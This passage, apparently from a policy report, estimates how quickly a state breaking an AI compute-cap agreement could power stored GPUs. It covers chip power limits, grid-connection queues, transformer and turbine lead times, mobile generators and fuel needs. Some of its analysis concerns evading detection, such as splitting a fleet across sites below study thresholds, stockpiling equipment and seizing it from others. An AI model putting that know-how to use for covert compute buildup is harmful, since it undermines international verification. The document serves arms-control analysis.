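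| ViT-L/16 (images) | 85% | 38% | 72% | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B (language) | 82% | 32% | 65% | 26% |

An H100 limited to 400 watts trained a small language model at 82 percent of full speed with 57 percent of the chip power. An H200 lost twice as much speed at the same limit. The H200 was faster than the H100 at 700 watts but slower at 400. Its memory supplies data quickly enough for it to use the extra power, so it slows more when that power is taken away. The H100s in this test had unusually slow memory, at 2.4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35 for the version in Afzal and colleagues' tests. More typical H100s would probably fall between the two columns.

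These tests are small. Ujeniya and colleagues' GPUs exchanged no data, and their matrix test used 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training doesn't need. The other tests included only one language-model training workload, and that model had 8 billion parameters. Both groups measured the power used by the GPUs but not by most of the equipment around them.

Emerald AI, a company that wants data centers to lower their demand when the grid is short of power, tested language models more thoroughly. In *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026) reported 131 training runs of about 30 minutes each on 8 to 32 H200s. They divided the percentage of GPU power saved by the percentage of speed lost, so a ratio of 2 means that a 20 percent power cut slows training by 10 percent. Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, had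 a median ratio of 1.27. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, had a median of 1.43 in pretraining and 2.10 in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Colangelo and colleagues traced the differences to memory. A power limit slows the H200's arithmetic but not its memory, so a job that often waits for memory loses less speed.

### When a lower limit pays

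The ratio from Emerald AI makes it possible to test whether running more chips at a lower limit is worthwhile. Suppose GPUs account for a share s of all the IT power at full speed. Cutting GPU power by a fraction x cuts total power per chip by s × x, and the state can use the savings to run more chips. Total speed then rises only if the speed lost per chip is smaller than s × x. In terms of the ratio, the condition is

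power saved ÷ speed lost > 1 ÷ s

An H100's 700-watt rating is 48 percent of the earlier estimate of about 1,450 watts of IT power per chip, so the ratio has to exceed 2.1. With Meta's rack budget of 1,110 watts per chip, which leaves out the main network, the threshold falls to 1.6. The H200 is also rated at 700 watts, so its thresholds would be similar in a similar server. For Meta's GB200s, the projections imply 350 to 550 watts of fixed power per GPU and a threshold of about 1.3 to 1.5.

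| Chip and evidence | Power saved ÷ speed lost | Needed to gain |
|---|---|---|
| GB200 at 1,000 W, simulated by Meta | 3.3 | 1.3–1.5 |
| GB200 at 900 W, simulated by Meta | 2.1 | 1.3–1.5 |
| H100 at 400 W, Llama 3 8B, measured | 2.4 | 1.6–2.1 |
| H200 at 400 W, Llama 3 8B, measured | 1.2 | 1.6–2.1 |
| H200, dense models, measured median | 1.27 | 1.6–2.1 |
| H200, mixture-of-experts pretraining, measured median | 1.43 | 1.6–2.1 |

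The ratios in the two Llama rows are calculated as if the chips drew as much power as their limits allowed. If they drew less than 700 watts at the top setting, the saving was smaller and the ratios should be lower.

By this test, a state with H200s would do best to run as many as it can at or near full power and leave the rest in storage. The two sets of H200 measurements come from different laboratories and agree closely, but both may somewhat understate the benefit of limiting power. Emerald AI's ratio averages over all the limits down to 200 watts, where performance collapses, so a mild limit of perhaps 600 watts could still bring a small gain. GPUs in a cluster of 100,000 also spend more time waiting for data from one another than GPUs in a group of 32, so slowing their arithmetic should slow training less. Meta's simulation includes that waiting, which may be one reason for its better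 ratios.

Locking a chip's clock frequency can yield more computation per watt than setting a power limit. In a stress test on an H200, Afzal and colleagues got about 100 billion operations per second per watt with a locked clock and about 80 with a power limit, a 25 percent gain. They compared the most efficient setting of each kind and counted only the chip's power, so a data center would gain less. They tested molecular simulations and stress programs and left language models to future work.

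### What spare chips recover when half the power is missing

Suppose the state owns 100,000 H100s but has electricity for only half of them. It can't simply run the whole fleet at half power. Each chip, with the equipment around it, needs about 1,450 watts of IT power, so dividing the available electricity among all 100,000 would give each about 727 watts. The surrounding equipment alone may need up to 754 watts per chip, which would leave nothing for the GPUs.

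The state could run about 63,000 chips at 400 watts each. At 82 percent speed, they would do the work of 51,700 chips at full power, and the run would take 283 days instead of 293. With Meta's smaller rack power budget, the state could run 68,600 chips and finish in 260 days. Either way, the 13,000 to 19,000 extra chips would need their own servers, racks, cooling and network connections, and they would shorten the run by only 10 to 33 days. For more typical H100s, which have faster memory, the saving would probably be smaller.

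Meta's projection for GB200s gives a similar result. If the full fleet had been running at 1,200 watts per chip, half the power would support 54 to 55 percent of the original training speed, so the run would take about 1.8 times as long. If the owner had already planned for 1,000 watts per chip, as Meta more or less did, the plan would already include the efficiency gain from running chips at lower power, and halving the power would double the length of the run.

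Go (2025), in *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training*, found that fewer GPUs with more memory can outperform a larger number when communication is the bottleneck, though only with careful tuning. Chips of the same model also vary. One of Ujeniya and colleagues' H200s consistently drew about 10 percent more memory power than the others. In synchronous training, all the GPUs wait for the slowest one after each step, so a chip that slows more than its neighbors at the same power limit delays them all. For the same reason, Ardestani and colleagues recommend spreading a power cut evenly over every GPU in a job instead of taking it from a few.

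### Newest chips first

A mixed fleet offers a larger gain. If the state had 50,000 H100s and 20,000 GB200s, the two groups would have the same total computing rate. By the earlier estimates, the H100s would need 72.5 MW of IT power and the GB200s 38 MW, for a total of 110.5 MW. With half of that, the state could run all the GB200s and use the remaining 17 MW for about 12,000 H100s. It would keep 62 percent of its computing rate, and the example run would take about 236 days instead of 293.

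The advantage grows with the share of stored chips that are newer models. If the state has more GB200s than it can power, it can leave every H100 off. Meta projects that GB200s would train 1.9 times as fast as H100s on the same site power, which would almost make up for losing half the electricity supply.

Two sets of measurements suggest that newer chips don't always do much more work per joule. In the weather-model experiments, H100s finished about a quarter sooner than A100s but used nearly the same energy. On four GPUs, the H100s used 115.6 kilowatt-hours and the A100s used 120.7; on 32 GPUs, the figures were 174.3 and 175.7. The H100s in the four-GPU run averaged about 275 watts each, so they were far from fully occupied. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) compares two more recent Nvidia chips, the B200 and the newer B300. The B300 handled 11 percent more images per joule than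 the B200 with a large vision transformer, a model built mainly from big matrix multiplications. With ResNet-50, which consists of many small operations, the B300 handled less than half as many images per joule as the B200.

Large language models are also built mainly from large matrix multiplications, so they should benefit more from newer chips than a small weather model does. A state would still be wise to try a short run on each type of chip before allocating its power, and it may not have time to tune its software for chips that have just come out of storage. Using two generations in one run is even harder. The engineers would have to give the slower chips less work per step, or the GB200s would spend much of their time waiting for the H100s.

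### How long a run can last

If a power shortage mostly makes training take longer, the state needs to know how long a training run can be. The most familiar worry about long runs is equipment failure. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) mentions Meta's log of training OPT, an early language model. Meta used 128 servers, and breakdowns kept it from training for more than one or two days without interruption.

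A longer run on fewer chips shouldn't have more chip failures. If each chip has a constant chance of failing per hour, then 50,000 chips running for 293 days will have as many failures as 100,000 chips running for 146 days. The failures come half as often, so the cluster spends a smaller share of its time restarting. The unpowered half of the fleet also provides spare parts. Other risks, such as grid outages, increase with the length of the run, and a 293-day run will almost certainly include hot months, when cooling takes more power.

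Outdated methods were the subject of Sevilla and colleagues' article. They imagined a developer who has to finish by a fixed date and can choose when to start. Starting early allows more time for training, while starting late allows the use of better hardware. If hardware improves at a continuous rate g per year, the computation completed for each dollar by the deadline is proportional to

e^(g × start date) × (deadline − start date)

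This is greatest when the run lasts 1/g years. Sevilla and colleagues put hardware progress at 0.281 per year, which gives a limit of 3.6 years. Adding software progress of 0.541 per year shortens the limit to 1.2 years, which is where their main figure of 14 to 15 months comes from. Growing budgets are another reason to wait, and including them shortens the limit to 6.5 months.

These numbers are now mostly outdated because the software estimate came from image-recognition models of the 2010s. Epoch AI later updated the calculation using yearly improvements of 3 times for software and 1.35 times for hardware, which gave a limit of 8.6 months, with a range of about 6 to 14. It also found that frontier training runs had been getting 1.4 times as long each year since 2020 and would reach the limit around 2027.

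A halt in chip production removes much of the reason to wait. With a fixed stock of chips, neither better hardware nor bigger budgets can help, so g includes only software progress. If software improves threefold per year, the limit rises from 8.6 to 10.9 months. The change is modest because software already accounted for most of the progress in the calculation. Epoch AI's range for software progress, from twofold to sixfold per year, gives limits of about 17 and 7 months. An agreement that also slowed research on training methods would raise the limit further, and with no progress at all there would be no limit under this argument.

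A state breaking an agreement wants to finish a run of a given quality as soon as possible, a slightly different aim from that of the developer Sevilla and colleagues consider. The same rule still follows, that waiting for better methods brings the finish forward only if the run would otherwise last longer than 1/g. If software improves threefold a year, this threshold is 10.9 months. The half-powered run would take 293 days, or 9.6 months, so the state should start at once. The quarter-powered run would take 19 months if started immediately, but the state could finish in 17 by waiting about six months and then training for 10.9 months with better methods.

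A developer might not have to choose between starting a run early and using better methods. In the LessWrong discussion of *The longest training run*, a reader objected that developers regularly save a run's progress and can resume it after improving the method. This works for some improvements, but often not for a new model design, because the saved weights fit the old one.

The chance of being found grows with the length of a secret run, and may limit it more than failures or old methods do. If other states had, for illustration, a 5 percent chance of finding the site in each month of operation, the chance that they would find it before the run ended would be 22 percent for the full fleet, 39 percent for half and 63 percent for a quarter. The monthly chance might be lower for a site with half the power, and would also depend on satellite images and grid data. Discovery also matters more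 when much of the run remains, because other states have longer to respond. If they found the site at the start, they would have under five months before the full fleet finished, which is less than the seven-month response window in Gan's example, but more than nine months before the half-powered fleet finished.

### Starting before all the power arrives

The comparison so far has kept the power supply constant, but a state would probably keep adding to it. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips in the middle of a training run with some engineering effort, so stored chips could join a run as power for them became available.

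If half the power is available immediately and the rest comes after 90 days, half the fleet can spend those 90 days doing work that would take the full fleet 45. The full fleet then needs another 101 days, so the run ends on day 191. If the state waited for all the power before starting, the run would end on day 236. The simple formula for breakout time, which adds the whole training run to the longest preparation, therefore overstates the time for a state that can start with part of its supply. Even a few tens of megawatts on the first day would shorten the breakout, as long as the rest of the supply followed within months.

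## Queue records: how long a grid connection takes

A state that starts with part of its fleet still needs power for the rest, and the public grid is the obvious source. Joining a large load (a large user of electricity) to the grid takes study, approval and construction, a process called interconnection. Data center developers in the United States and Europe often wait years for it. A government connecting its own site could skip some of that wait, and the records of ordinary applicants are useful for estimating how much.

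### The steps of a connection

*Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025), from ERCOT, the operator of the grid that serves most of Texas, covers the steps for connecting any site that will draw 75 MW or more. The developer first tells the local transmission utility how much power the site needs and when. The utility then simulates the grid with the new load added, to see whether lines would overload or the voltage would become unstable after a fault. If the grid can't carry the full load, the utility identifies the necessary upgrades, and the site may start with less power until they are finished.

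The developer next signs agreements, provides financial security and gives the utility notice to proceed. The utility generally starts building only after these steps are complete.

| Step | Usual time |
|---|---|
| Application | Weeks |
| System study | About 7 months planned for the first Texas batch; about 2 years in the PJM region's present process |
| Agreements and security | Up to 180 days in Texas |
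| Grid upgrades | From nothing to several years; 30 months planned for one long Texas line |
| Substation | About 2 to 3 years if the transformers still have to be ordered |
| Energizing | Weeks to a few months |

The times for the application, the substation and energizing are rough estimates. Energizing can take months because ERCOT first has to add the site to its model of the grid, check its meters and include it in a quarterly stability assessment.

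The utility studies the request first, and ERCOT's reviews of that study can then take up to 40 business days, or eight weeks. The utility may have to repeat its study. Many requests are for 1 GW or more, so one new project nearby can change the result for everybody else.

A state that can split its training run across several sites could keep each one below the 75 MW threshold. By the earlier estimates, 100,000 H100s need 174 to 203 MW, or 58 to 68 MW at each of three sites. Under rules like those in Texas, none of the three would need the large-load study. Each would still need the local utility's agreement and a substation with spare capacity.

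### Texas: requests and connected sites

ERCOT's queue of large loads grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By June 2026 it had reached 474 GW, about 90 percent of it for data centers, ERCOT's chief executive told the state senate (Vegas 2026, *ERCOT Update*). The Texas grid's record demand is a little over 90 GW.

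ERCOT also has a queue for generators, which are power plants and batteries that would sell electricity to the grid. It held 463 GW at the end of June 2026, mostly solar and batteries. The two queues have similar totals by coincidence, and the difference between them can't be used to predict a surplus or shortage, because developers won't build everything in either queue.

Most of the load requests are at an early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives the breakdown for April 2026, when the total was 445.8 GW:

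| Status of the load | GW | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No study submitted to ERCOT | 321 | 72% |
| Study under review | 93.7 | 21% |
| Agreements and security in place | 22 | 5% |
| Approved to energize, not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Observed running | 5.9 | 1.3% |

Most of the requests were less than a year old, so the 1.3 percent isn't a success rate. But the 5.9 GW includes everything that ERCOT has tracked to completion since 2022, and it would be less than a tenth of even the much smaller queue at the end of 2024. Some requests are duplicates, because developers apply in several places and build in one. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs the state's utility commission, said that "a lot of that load will not actually come here" (Kern 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*).

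The small numbers at the bottom of the table matter more for a stored fleet than the large ones at the top. The 3.2 GW covers finished sites that have permission to draw power. At 174 MW per 100,000 chips, this could run about 1.8 million H100s if the halls suited them and the government took the sites from their owners. Even the ordinary rate of new connections is large compared with a fleet's needs. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the load observed running rose by about 0.6 GW, enough for about 340,000 H100s.

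ERCOT now studies large loads in groups. For the first group, called Batch Zero, ERCOT will determine how many megawatts each project that needs an allocation can have in each year from 2028 to 2032. By late July 2026, 326 projects totaling about 205 GW were eligible. Another 362 projects lacked either a qualifying study or a computer model of their equipment. ERCOT planned to start the batch study by September 2 and deliver the results by April 9, 2027.

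### The Texas pause of August 2026

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections to the ERCOT grid, pending an audit of the projects' eligibility, ownership and effects on nearby communities. The law firm Gibson Dunn argues in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* that the order is not a moratorium on data center development, because developers could keep building. The research firm BNEF estimated that the order could delay 49.8 GW of load and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

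In September, Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing air and other permits for these projects. The agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, but the first group of about 300 projects seeking grid connections had to wait until mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

In early December, ERCOT planned to complete the audit by December 10 and present the findings a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Another pause may follow, since governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has pledged a moratorium when she takes office in January.

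These four months of delay were purely procedural, since the order changed nothing about Texas's lines, transformers or power stations. A government that can hold back hundreds of projects by letter could presumably exempt one of its own. The delay may also continue after the pause ends. In its *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026), ERCOT told regulators in August that it did not yet know how the audit would affect the April deadline for Batch Zero.

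### PJM, Northern Virginia and the federal rules

PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Large users there apply to their local utilities, so PJM has no load queue directly comparable to ERCOT's. It started a registry of large loads only on October 12, 2026. In its 2025 forecast, peak demand grows by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, and data centers account for 30 GW of that. This figure is much smaller than the Texas one partly because it is a forecast of use, not a count of requests.

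Northern Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers and lies inside PJM. Dominion Energy, the main utility there, said in 2024 that new sites above 100 MW might wait up to seven years for a grid connection. By September 2025, Dominion had about 47 GW of data center capacity under contract, at stages from early engineering work to signed supply agreements.

PJM also has a shortage of power stations, which a new line would not solve. *DOE Presses PJM On Ratepayer Protections From Large Load Costs* (Howland, 2026) reports that PJM missed its reserve margin targets in its last two main capacity auctions, and that its plan to buy another 6.8 GW was on hold in October. A government could still run a fleet there by cutting off other customers during the hours when power is scarcest.

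The United States has no national rule on large-load connections. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules or propose better ones. ERCOT was not included because its grid is largely outside FERC's authority. The orders did not themselves change any rules, as the law firm Foley explains in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. All six operators have since filed proposals, which differ by region. According to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026), no single national approach is emerging.

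PJM wants to study new loads and new generators together in a single 12-month cycle. It claims in its filing that this "should be twice as fast as the current process," according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*, so the current process presumably takes about two years. Even if FERC approves, PJM doesn't expect to accept the first applications until late November 2027, and results would follow around the end of 2028.

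Several operators also propose to connect large users sooner if they accept interruptions. PJM's version would require a customer to cut its demand within five minutes of an instruction. A training run that regularly saves its progress could tolerate this if the cuts were rare, but in some regions they might not be. The Southwest Power Pool, which serves the central United States, proposes one service that would switch customers off whenever the local price exceeded $25 per megawatt-hour, well below the triggers in other regions.

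A related dispute in PJM shows why ordinary priority rules are hard to settle. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail large users that had not arranged matching generation. Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, reports that FERC found the plan appeared discriminatory and intruded on the states' powers. Either objection would matter less to a national government acting in an emergency.

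### Great Britain, Ireland and the United Arab Emirates

Britain's queue has grown much as Texas's has. The energy regulator, Ofgem, reported that requests for new demand connections rose from 41 GW in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. A connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in the United Kingdom, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Scotland has a lot of wind power that the lines to England can't always carry, which probably makes a new load there easier to serve.

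Data centers use more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity. The grid operator largely stopped offering new connections around Dublin and did not expect to resume before 2028. In December 2025, the regulator adopted a national policy that requires new data centers to provide enough generation or storage to match their demand, either on site or nearby.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project in the United Arab Emirates takes 22 months from approval to first operation, compared with 24 in the United States and 34 in the United Kingdom. These times are shorter than grid waits alone because they include sites that generate their own power and leave out early planning and land permits. The Emirati figure excludes any delay from the recent war between the United States and Iran.

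### Transformers, circuit breakers and switchgear

A site that has its approvals may still lack a transformer. The International Energy Agency's *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025), which drew on an industry survey, found that buyers waited up to four years for large power transformers and two to three years for cables. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average US wait for a power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, in the second quarter of 2025.

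Waits for other equipment vary more with voltage and manufacturer. High-voltage circuit breakers, which disconnect a line or transformer after a fault, have recently taken roughly two to three years to arrive in the United States. Medium-voltage switchgear has taken about a year.

A state could buy all of these before it broke an agreement, and an agreement that counted only chips would not stop it. For 100,000 H100s, three 80 MW transformers would be enough, with perhaps a fourth as a spare. Switchgear and breakers are fairly simple to store. Transformers are harder, because an 80 MW unit can weigh around a hundred tons and has to be kept dry and tested from time to time. Each transformer also has to match the voltage of its line, so the state would need to choose its sites, or at least a common voltage, when it ordered them.

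A government that had not planned ahead could take a utility's spare transformers or divert another customer's order, which an ordinary developer cannot do. Published lead times therefore overstate the wait for a government that needs only a few transformers. They are more accurate for a fleet that needs several gigawatts, because no utility keeps enough spares to supply it.

The state can stockpile cable and steel for a transmission line, but crews still have to clear the route, pour foundations, raise towers and string the wires.

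### How much of the wait is procedure

A long power line is the clearest case in which construction takes most of the time. The Texas utility Oncor applied on December 15, 2025 to build a 765,000-volt line about 180 miles long. Utility Dive reported that Oncor expected a decision in June 2026 and, if regulators approved, a working line by December 2028. On that schedule, approval takes six months and construction takes thirty, so waiving approval would save only a sixth of the total. These are planned dates, and they leave out the time Oncor spent choosing routes before it applied.

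Procedure takes up a larger share of the wait when a site needs only a substation and a short line. PJM says it can save about a year by combining its studies, without building anything faster. In Texas, the batch study takes seven months and the agreements take up to six, for a total of about 13 months. If procedure usually takes 13 to 24 months, and equipment and construction take another 24 to 30, procedure accounts for roughly a third to a half of the wait.

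The next table estimates what remains for such a site as the government removes one obstacle after another.

| Position of the site | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Ordinary applicant | 3 to 4.5 years |
| Government puts it first and waives the studies | 2 to 2.5 years |
| Government also has the transformers and breakers in stock | A year or less |
| Nearby substation already has spare capacity, and the site accepts interruptions | A few months |

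The last two rows are judgments, because no queue records cover such cases. One commercial project suggests that a year is realistic. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the first phase of OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, received 147 MW after 13 months, including the time to build the data halls. But Abilene was an unusually favorable site, and a state that had to build a long line would still need years, whatever requirements it waived.

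ERCOT warns that data centers tend to disconnect themselves during ordinary voltage disturbances, which can destabilize the grid by suddenly leaving it with surplus power. A government that skipped the studies and connected several hundred megawatts could therefore black out the region and interrupt its own training run. Engineers could limit the risk by studying only that site during construction and raising the load in stages.

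With equipment in stock, a grid connection would probably be ready before a new data center was, since Epoch AI gives typical lead times of one to two years for a data center and two to three for a very large one. The connection would determine when the chips could start running mainly if the state already had suitable halls without power.

### What firms would pay to skip the queue

Ordinary applicants also have good reason to hurry. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay costs a 100 MW data center in the United States about $550 million over its lifetime, or 5.5 percent of its value. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million. A three-month delay costs about $178 million, mostly because the owner loses revenue from expensive chips.

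These are modeled losses rather than payments, and they rest on assumptions about what customers will pay for computing. But developers' behavior is consistent with them. Data centers in Texas now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas plants, according to Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, and many developers choose such plants to avoid waiting for the grid. Since firms already spend heavily to get power sooner, a state is unlikely to get it much faster just by spending more. Its advantage is the legal authority to move its site to the front of the queue and take equipment or electricity from others.

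The records also come from a boom that a compute cap would probably end. About 90 percent of the Texas queue is data centers, and many would drop out if their owners could no longer run more AI chips. With a shorter queue, connection studies would need to be redone less often, and transformer factories would have smaller backlogs. A state that broke an agreement several years after it took effect would therefore probably wait less time than applicants do today, unless other industries had taken up the spare capacity by then.

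## Order books and fuel arithmetic: gas turbines, engines and mobile generators

A state that can't wait for a grid connection can generate electricity at the data center. A gas turbine burns fuel in compressed air and uses the hot gas to spin a generator. Engines use pistons to spin the generator, and fuel cells turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction without burning it. Heavy-duty turbines are the large stationary machines in utility power stations. Aeroderivative turbines are smaller, are based on aircraft engines and are quicker to install.

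The next table compares the choices for a site that needs 200 MW, about what 100,000 H100s draw with cooling. The five-year wait for heavy-duty turbines is Mitsubishi's figure. The other figures are rough estimates based on typical equipment, and the last column leaves out spare machines.

| Source | Size of one unit | Wait for a new unit | Installation | Efficiency | Units for 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
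| Heavy-duty turbine | 50–500 MW | 5 years or more | 1–3 years | 34–44% alone, 50–64% with a steam turbine | 1–4 |
| Aeroderivative turbine | 30–60 MW | 2–5 years | 4–12 months | 36–43% | 4–7 |
| Gas engine | 2–20 MW | 1–3 years | 3–12 months | 40–49% | 10–100 |
| Diesel engine | 2–3 MW | 1–2 years | 1–6 months | 38–45% | 67–100 |
| Fuel cell | about 0.3 MW | 6 months to 2 years | 2–9 months | 50–60% | about 670 |
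| Trailer-mounted turbine | 5–35 MW | 1–3 years, or weeks if one is free | 2–8 weeks | 30–38% | 6–40 |
| Power ship | 30–470 MW | A year or more, or weeks if one is free | 1–3 months | 40–48% | 1–7 |
| Solar with batteries | Any size | A few months | 1–2 years | – | Nearly 2 million panels |

The wait for delivery and the installation time partly overlap, because crews can prepare the ground and lay cables before the machines arrive. A power ship needs a berth, fuel and a power line to the data center, so it suits only sites near a coast or a large river.

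Solar power avoids the wait for turbines and the need for fuel, but a training cluster also runs at night. A 200 MW site uses 4,800 MWh a day. One megawatt of panels in a sunny desert produces about 5 MWh a day on average, so the site needs at least 960 MW of panels, or about 1,100 MW to cover battery losses and short winter days. Batteries must supply about 3,300 MWh to cover the 16 or 17 hours a day without useful sun. The panels would cover more than 20 square kilometers, and training would still slow down in cloudy weeks.

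### The queue for large turbines

GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines. GE Vernova had 116 GW under contract at the end of June 2026, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Only 53 GW of this was firm orders, and the other 63 GW was slot reservations.

A slot reservation holds a place in the factory's schedule for a customer who isn't ready to order. Bloomberg's *Booming Power Demand Means Longer Wait for GE Vernova Customers* (2025) explains that GE Vernova moves a reservation into its backlog only after the customer has taken steps such as choosing a site and obtaining permits. Some reserved turbines may therefore never be built, though customers turned 10 GW of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

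GE Vernova's total gas turbine orders and reservations have more than doubled since March 2025, when it had 29 GW of orders and 21 GW of reservations. The total reached 62 GW that September, according to GE Vernova (2025), and 83 GW in December. Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026) reports that it was 122 GW by the end of September 2026 and that the company expected at least 130 GW by the end of the year.

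GE Vernova planned to raise its output to 20 GW a year in the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If it meets those targets and produces about 27 GW in 2029, it will deliver the 122 GW by the middle of 2031. The 53 GW of firm orders alone would take until about the end of 2028. These dates could slip, because the company shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of 12 GW a year.

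Siemens Energy had about 60 GW of orders in the spring of 2026 and was "booked out" until its 2028 fiscal year, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). It expected orders and reservations to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of September. The company's November results were consistent with that forecast, with orders at its gas division up 45.9 percent over the year to 32.8 billion euros, as *Bir yılda 4,1 milyar Euro net kâr! Siemens Energy rekor kırdı* (2026) reports.

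Mitsubishi's queue is at least as long. S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026) quotes Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi's power business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, as saying that lead times had grown from two years just after the pandemic to five years or more, and that the company was signing contracts for delivery in 2031 to 2034. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (2026) reports signing contracts to supply 31 large turbines in the last nine months of 2025, nearly twice as many as in the same months of 2024.

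Most of a five-year wait for gas turbines is spent behind other customers. At 20 GW a year, GE Vernova's factories finish 250 MW of turbines about every five days. A government with authority over a factory could take the next turbines and delay the other customers by a few days. Money alone would help little, as with grid connections, because data center developers already pay extra for early delivery. Tobias Hang, head of investor relations at Siemens Energy, said that for these buyers speed is "currently more critical than efficiency".

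A state that already had a heavy-duty turbine would still need a year or more to build a large power station around it. Getting power from these turbines therefore takes years for nearly everybody, and many months at best for a government that seizes one already on its way to a prepared site.

### Small and second-hand machines

Smaller machines have usually come into service sooner because more companies make them, each one takes less time to build, and the site needs less heavy construction. GE Vernova sold 61 aeroderivative turbines in the second quarter of 2026. At 30 to 50 MW each, they would total about 2 to 3 GW, enough to power more than a million H100s.

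But the boom has reached these machines too. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, a Japanese maker of small and medium turbines, has orders stretching about five years ahead, its chairman told the newspaper Nikkei, according to ITHome's *三菱重工：美国 AI 数据中心需求推动燃气轮机订单创新高* (2026). Buyers can no longer assume that a new small turbine will arrive much sooner than a large one.

Piston engines still seem to be quicker. On September 21, 2026, Kodiak Gas Services, an American company that mainly supplies gas compressors, announced a contract to power a data center in West Texas with 76 MW from about 40 gas engines. TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Kodiak Gas Services* (2026) schedules installation between the last quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. Kodiak had begun placing equipment on the site by early November. The job should therefore take about three to six months from the announcement, although Kodiak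 may have ordered the engines well before that. Kodiak also cut its planned 2026 spending on new power equipment from $400–450 million to $350–400 million because of delivery times.

Buying a used machine avoids the factory queue. Delivery time depends instead on how quickly the buyer can find, inspect, repair, move and connect it. Old power stations, oil fields and canceled projects supply used turbines. A machine in good condition might be running at a new site within a few months, while one that needs new blades or a new control system could take a year. The supply is limited, and the best machines have probably gone to data centers already.

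### The mobile fleet and how much of it is free

Mobile generators are turbines and engines on trailers, skids or ships that an owner can move and connect without building a permanent power station. Executives at Solaris Energy, one of the main suppliers to American AI data centers, said in November 2026 that the company operates 1 GW of its own machines and another 3 GW that belong to other companies (Benzinga, *Solaris Energy Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

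Solaris has promised customers far more than the 1 GW. In September it had over 2 GW of long-term agreements with three technology companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is SEI Stock Rising Today?* (2026). It then signed a 15-year contract for about another 900 MW, bringing the total to roughly 3 GW. Its existing fleet and many of the machines it has yet to receive are presumably already committed to customers.

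The world's mobile generators might total 20 to 40 GW, though this estimate involves a good deal of guesswork. It includes several gigawatts of power ships owned by the Turkish company Karpowership, trailer-mounted turbines, and thousands of engines owned by rental firms such as Aggreko, many of them diesels of 2 MW or less. Rental firms need to keep some machines free for short jobs, so perhaps 2 to 6 GW is idle at any time, mostly in small engines scattered over many countries. A state could probably rent 50 MW within weeks, but 200 MW would mean collecting about a hundred 2 MW units from several owners, who would notice.

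A government can also seize machines that other people are using. Under Solaris's new 900 MW contract, the customer can move the equipment between locations. Without allowing for spares, 900 MW would run about 440,000 to 520,000 H100s. The government would also need the people who install and maintain the machines, and Solaris bought two companies in 2026 partly to get those skills.

A compute cap would make more generating equipment available. Hang put the ordinary market for gas turbines at 70 to 80 GW a year, out of a forecast total of 110 to 120 GW, with data centers accounting for much of the difference. If an agreement stopped new AI data centers, turbine demand might fall by about a third just as manufacturers finished expanding their factories. Equipment that now powers AI data centers could also go into storage, perhaps in the same country as the idled chips, and so be available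 to power them later.

### Fuel for 100 MW

Engineers describe a generator's fuel use by its heat rate, the British thermal units (Btu) of fuel that it burns per kilowatt-hour:

heat rate = 3,412 ÷ efficiency

A heat rate of 10,000 Btu per kilowatt-hour corresponds to 34 percent efficiency. That is typical of a small turbine that its maker rates at about 38 percent, because makers usually leave out the heat that escapes as water vapor in the exhaust, whereas gas suppliers charge for it. At this rate, 100 MW needs:

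100,000 kW × 24 hours × 10,000 Btu = 24,000 million Btu a day

The next table converts this into deliveries. It assumes pipeline gas with 1,037 Btu per cubic foot, road tankers that carry 10,000 gallons of liquefied natural gas (LNG), and diesel tankers that carry 8,000 gallons.

| Site power | Fuel per day, million Btu | Pipeline gas, million cubic feet per day | LNG tankers per day | Diesel tankers per day |
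|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 24,000 | 23 | 29 | 22 |
| 200 MW | 48,000 | 46 | 58 | 44 |
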